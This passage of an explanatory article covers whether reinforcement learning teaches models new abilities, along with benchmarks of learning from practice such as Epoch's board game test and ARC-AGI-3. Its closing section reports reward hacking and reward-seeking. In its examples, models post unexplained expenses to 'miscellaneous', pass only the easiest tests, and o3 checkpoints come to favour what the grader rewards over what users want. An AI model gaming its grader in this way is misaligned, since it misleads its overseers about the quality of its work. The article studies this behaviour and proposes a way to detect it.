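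The later choices mattered more. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so even though the trained model chose only 4% of them, it made about 250 choices per answer, and each one influenced what the base model wrote next.

The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Some of the narrowing that Yue's group observed after training therefore seems unnecessary for the gain in accuracy. However, Zhang and colleagues had to run both models at every step, so the method is useful for studying the gain but takes more compute than running the trained model alone.

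Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random numbers, which is another sign that RLVR can bring out existing abilities. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this earlier finding by training a Qwen model on 100 mathematics questions. Random rewards most often reinforce the answers a model already gives most often, which helps if those answers are usually right. OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong bias towards correct mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K after similar training. With random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, it lost ability in every area the researchers tested.

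### Can practice go beyond the base model?

Clay and colleagues also varied how often a model succeeded before training. They rewarded four models only for answers that contained a whole line from a film, "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". The table shows how often each model produced the line, in percent.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
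| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen3-8B is the largest of the four models, but it never produced the line, so it had nothing to learn from. Practice failed for a similar reason in Chu's card game when the model wasn't fine-tuned first.

Partial credit made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for getting closer to the line, measured by the number of characters it would have to change, its success rate rose from 0.5% to nearly 50%. They then tried partial credit on a single AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% after training with all-or-nothing rewards. Its success rate reached 92.2% when a language model gave it credit for each of five intermediate results.

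Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that RLVR can teach new behaviour, against Yue's conclusion, but that seems too strong. A model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue's measure it could already do so. The fairer test used a version that the researchers had first trained to avoid the correct answer. With partial credit, this version learned to reach some intermediate results, but it never gave the right answer in 128 test attempts. The experiment shows that partial credit can turn a rare success into a dependable one. It doesn't show that the model learned a method it could use on other problems, because training and testing used the same problem.

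There is a mathematical reason why partial credit helps. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, first released in March 2026, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analysed a simplified language model in which every question has one correct answer of N tokens. If the base model gives that answer with probability α, a form of RLVR can bring the error down to ε after a number of checks that grows roughly as

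(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

where γ measures how clearly the correct token stands out from the others at each step. A smaller α makes training slower. If the base model does no better than guessing among k options for each token, α is k^−N. With ten options and 20 tokens, that is one in 10²⁰, so practice would practically never produce a success to reinforce.

If the checker instead confirms each token as the model writes it, the model needs about ten guesses per token, or 200 in all. The proof shows more generally that when each step is rewarded, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the answer instead of exponentially. For most real tasks, though, nobody has a program that can mark every step correctly. A person who writes one has to know which intermediate results matter, and so supplies much of the procedure.

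Longer training may also extend what a model can do. ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The benefit was largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, the range of problems solved narrowed, as Yue had found, so the two results are compatible. By practicing on varied tasks, a model can apparently learn to combine simple operations into procedures it almost never completed before, whereas practice on familiar problems mostly makes its choices more consistent. However, ProRL's starting model had already learned to reason by training on a stronger model's solutions.

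A model's own attempts can supply some of that preparation. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 64 attempts per question from a model, along with its critiques of them. They kept only the critiques that had correctly judged whether the attempt was right. They then joined wrong and right attempts into single texts that always ended with a right one, linked by phrases such as "Let me reconsider". Fine-tuning on these texts produced lower scores than other kinds of preparation, but after RLVR the model did better on harder versions of the puzzles. The fine-tuning had shown it what checking and retrying look like, and practice then taught it to use them well.

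### Learning a board game from notes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a test of whether AI agents can get better with practice without being retrained, as a clerk does in the first weeks of a new job. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The agent gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, and plays the opening part of the game repeatedly. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Only the last playthroughs count towards the score, so the agent can use the earlier ones to experiment.

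The agent's weights don't change between games. When the record of play gets too long for the model's input, software replaces it with a summary, so the agent has to write down whatever it will need later. In effect it writes its own manual, but unlike the agents that wrote skill files from memory, it can learn something new before writing.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over up to 30 playthroughs. All three scored far below an experienced player who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than the previous year's models, but only because they started higher.

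The agents took too much damage throughout. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and can play for about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, so they could play for only about 7.7 rounds, not much better than the 5.3 expected from random play. The agents also experimented too little. Each used one type of starting deck in at least half of its practice games, although there were 32 broad types and the strongest might score twice as much as the weakest.

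Epoch also gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of, which raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives. The guide helped the agents more than their own practice did, but they remained far behind the expert, probably because they played individual turns badly. A later guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, helped more than the first.

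Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how Epoch recruited 15 players to find out how people learn the game. Thirteen finished. Players had up to ten playthroughs, using a text interface similar to the agents', and the last two counted. Epoch offered a bonus for scoring at least 10, which it labelled "better than AI". The highest score by any person so far is all 21 objectives.

Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary of the October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The rules allowed the card, and the best human player in the study had used it too. Other models had also played it without discovering how strong it could be. But the card let players avoid most of the problems the test was meant to pose, such as damage and slow travel, so Epoch banned it in September. Even under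 the ban, leading models' average scores rose above the human median, and some runs matched the best players.

A model can score highly without learning from practice if it plays well from the start, so Epoch compares two separate sets of runs. In one, the agent has ten playthroughs. In the other, it has only two and must score as highly as it can immediately. Its learning score is the difference between its results in the two sets. In July these scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models achieved two to three more.

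By early December, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had become the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with humans is approximate. Epoch measures human learning as the difference between a player's first two games and last two. The players knew their early games didn't count, which may have exaggerated their improvement, although Epoch saw nobody play those games carelessly.

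The test may also underestimate what models can learn. Generality Labs, which audited it in July, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping useful notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That seems right for measuring what an agent would learn when left alone with a job, but a company could make its own agent reorganise its notes regularly.

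### How much experience does a new game take?

ARC-AGI-3, a set of short puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, measures how quickly a system learns. The player sees a coloured grid of 64 by 64 squares and a list of permitted actions, but gets no rules or stated goal. It has to experiment to find out what the squares represent, what each action does and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game, so a system that solves a level by trying everything earns little credit.

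Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified model score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses the developer's own method to condense long conversations. In the standard setup, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. Much of the apparent slow learning in the standard setup therefore probably comes from the model losing its earlier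 reasoning and having to redo it.

In the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. For the baseline, ARC Prize tested roughly 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. By this measure, Astra needs less experience than people to learn a small game with fixed rules. The measure leaves out thinking, which was expensive; the 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

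Later models have improved on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

A better harness can have as large an effect as a better model. Zeng and Wang's group built one that has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without this harness and 95.4% with it. A little of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and keeping the better result, but this can't explain the 82-point gap. The model could evidently learn the games but did not organise its experience well by itself.

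These games are much shorter and tidier than a job. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 realistic tasks on which an agent works for at least 12 hours and receives feedback as it goes. Human experts would need an average of 57.2 hours for each task. ByteDance Seed reports in its announcement that scores follow a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shape on a logarithmic scale, and that the speed at which agents learn has doubled about every three months. This suggests that the recent improvement at learning from experience extends beyond games, at least where the agent gets regular feedback.

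### Learning to please the grader

Training strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not people wanted it. For example, an expense-report system rewarded whenever the totals agreed with the ledger could learn to post every unexplained difference to "miscellaneous". The programming models in Wen's study learned something similar when their reward came from the two easiest tests.

Besides these bad habits at particular tasks, a model might learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because in most training tasks the grader rewards what the user wants, so a model behaves the same way whether it is trying to satisfy the grader or the user.

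Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate reward-seeking from skill in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one kind of behaviour and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behaviour it produced. Versions from later in the run more often produced the behaviour the grader rewarded. The extra practice apparently strengthened a tendency to seek reward, in addition to any skill it taught. The result doesn't show how strong this tendency is in released models, which also receive safety training.

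*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. If a model practises 100 different tasks equally often, a trick that helps with one task is reinforced in about 1% of the training, while a habit of guessing what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all of it. Checking one's work carefully is also useful in every task, so variety should strengthen good general habits too.

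The usual advice is to vary the practice, which seems to help a model acquire procedures that carry over to new tasks. If the prediction is right, varied practice may also make the model attend more to its grader. A firm that trained a system on its expense reports could keep one check out of the training, for example by having a clerk examine the receipts behind a random sample of reports. If the automatic score kept rising while the clerk's findings did not improve, the system would probably be learning to satisfy the automatic grader rather than to handle the expense reports correctly.
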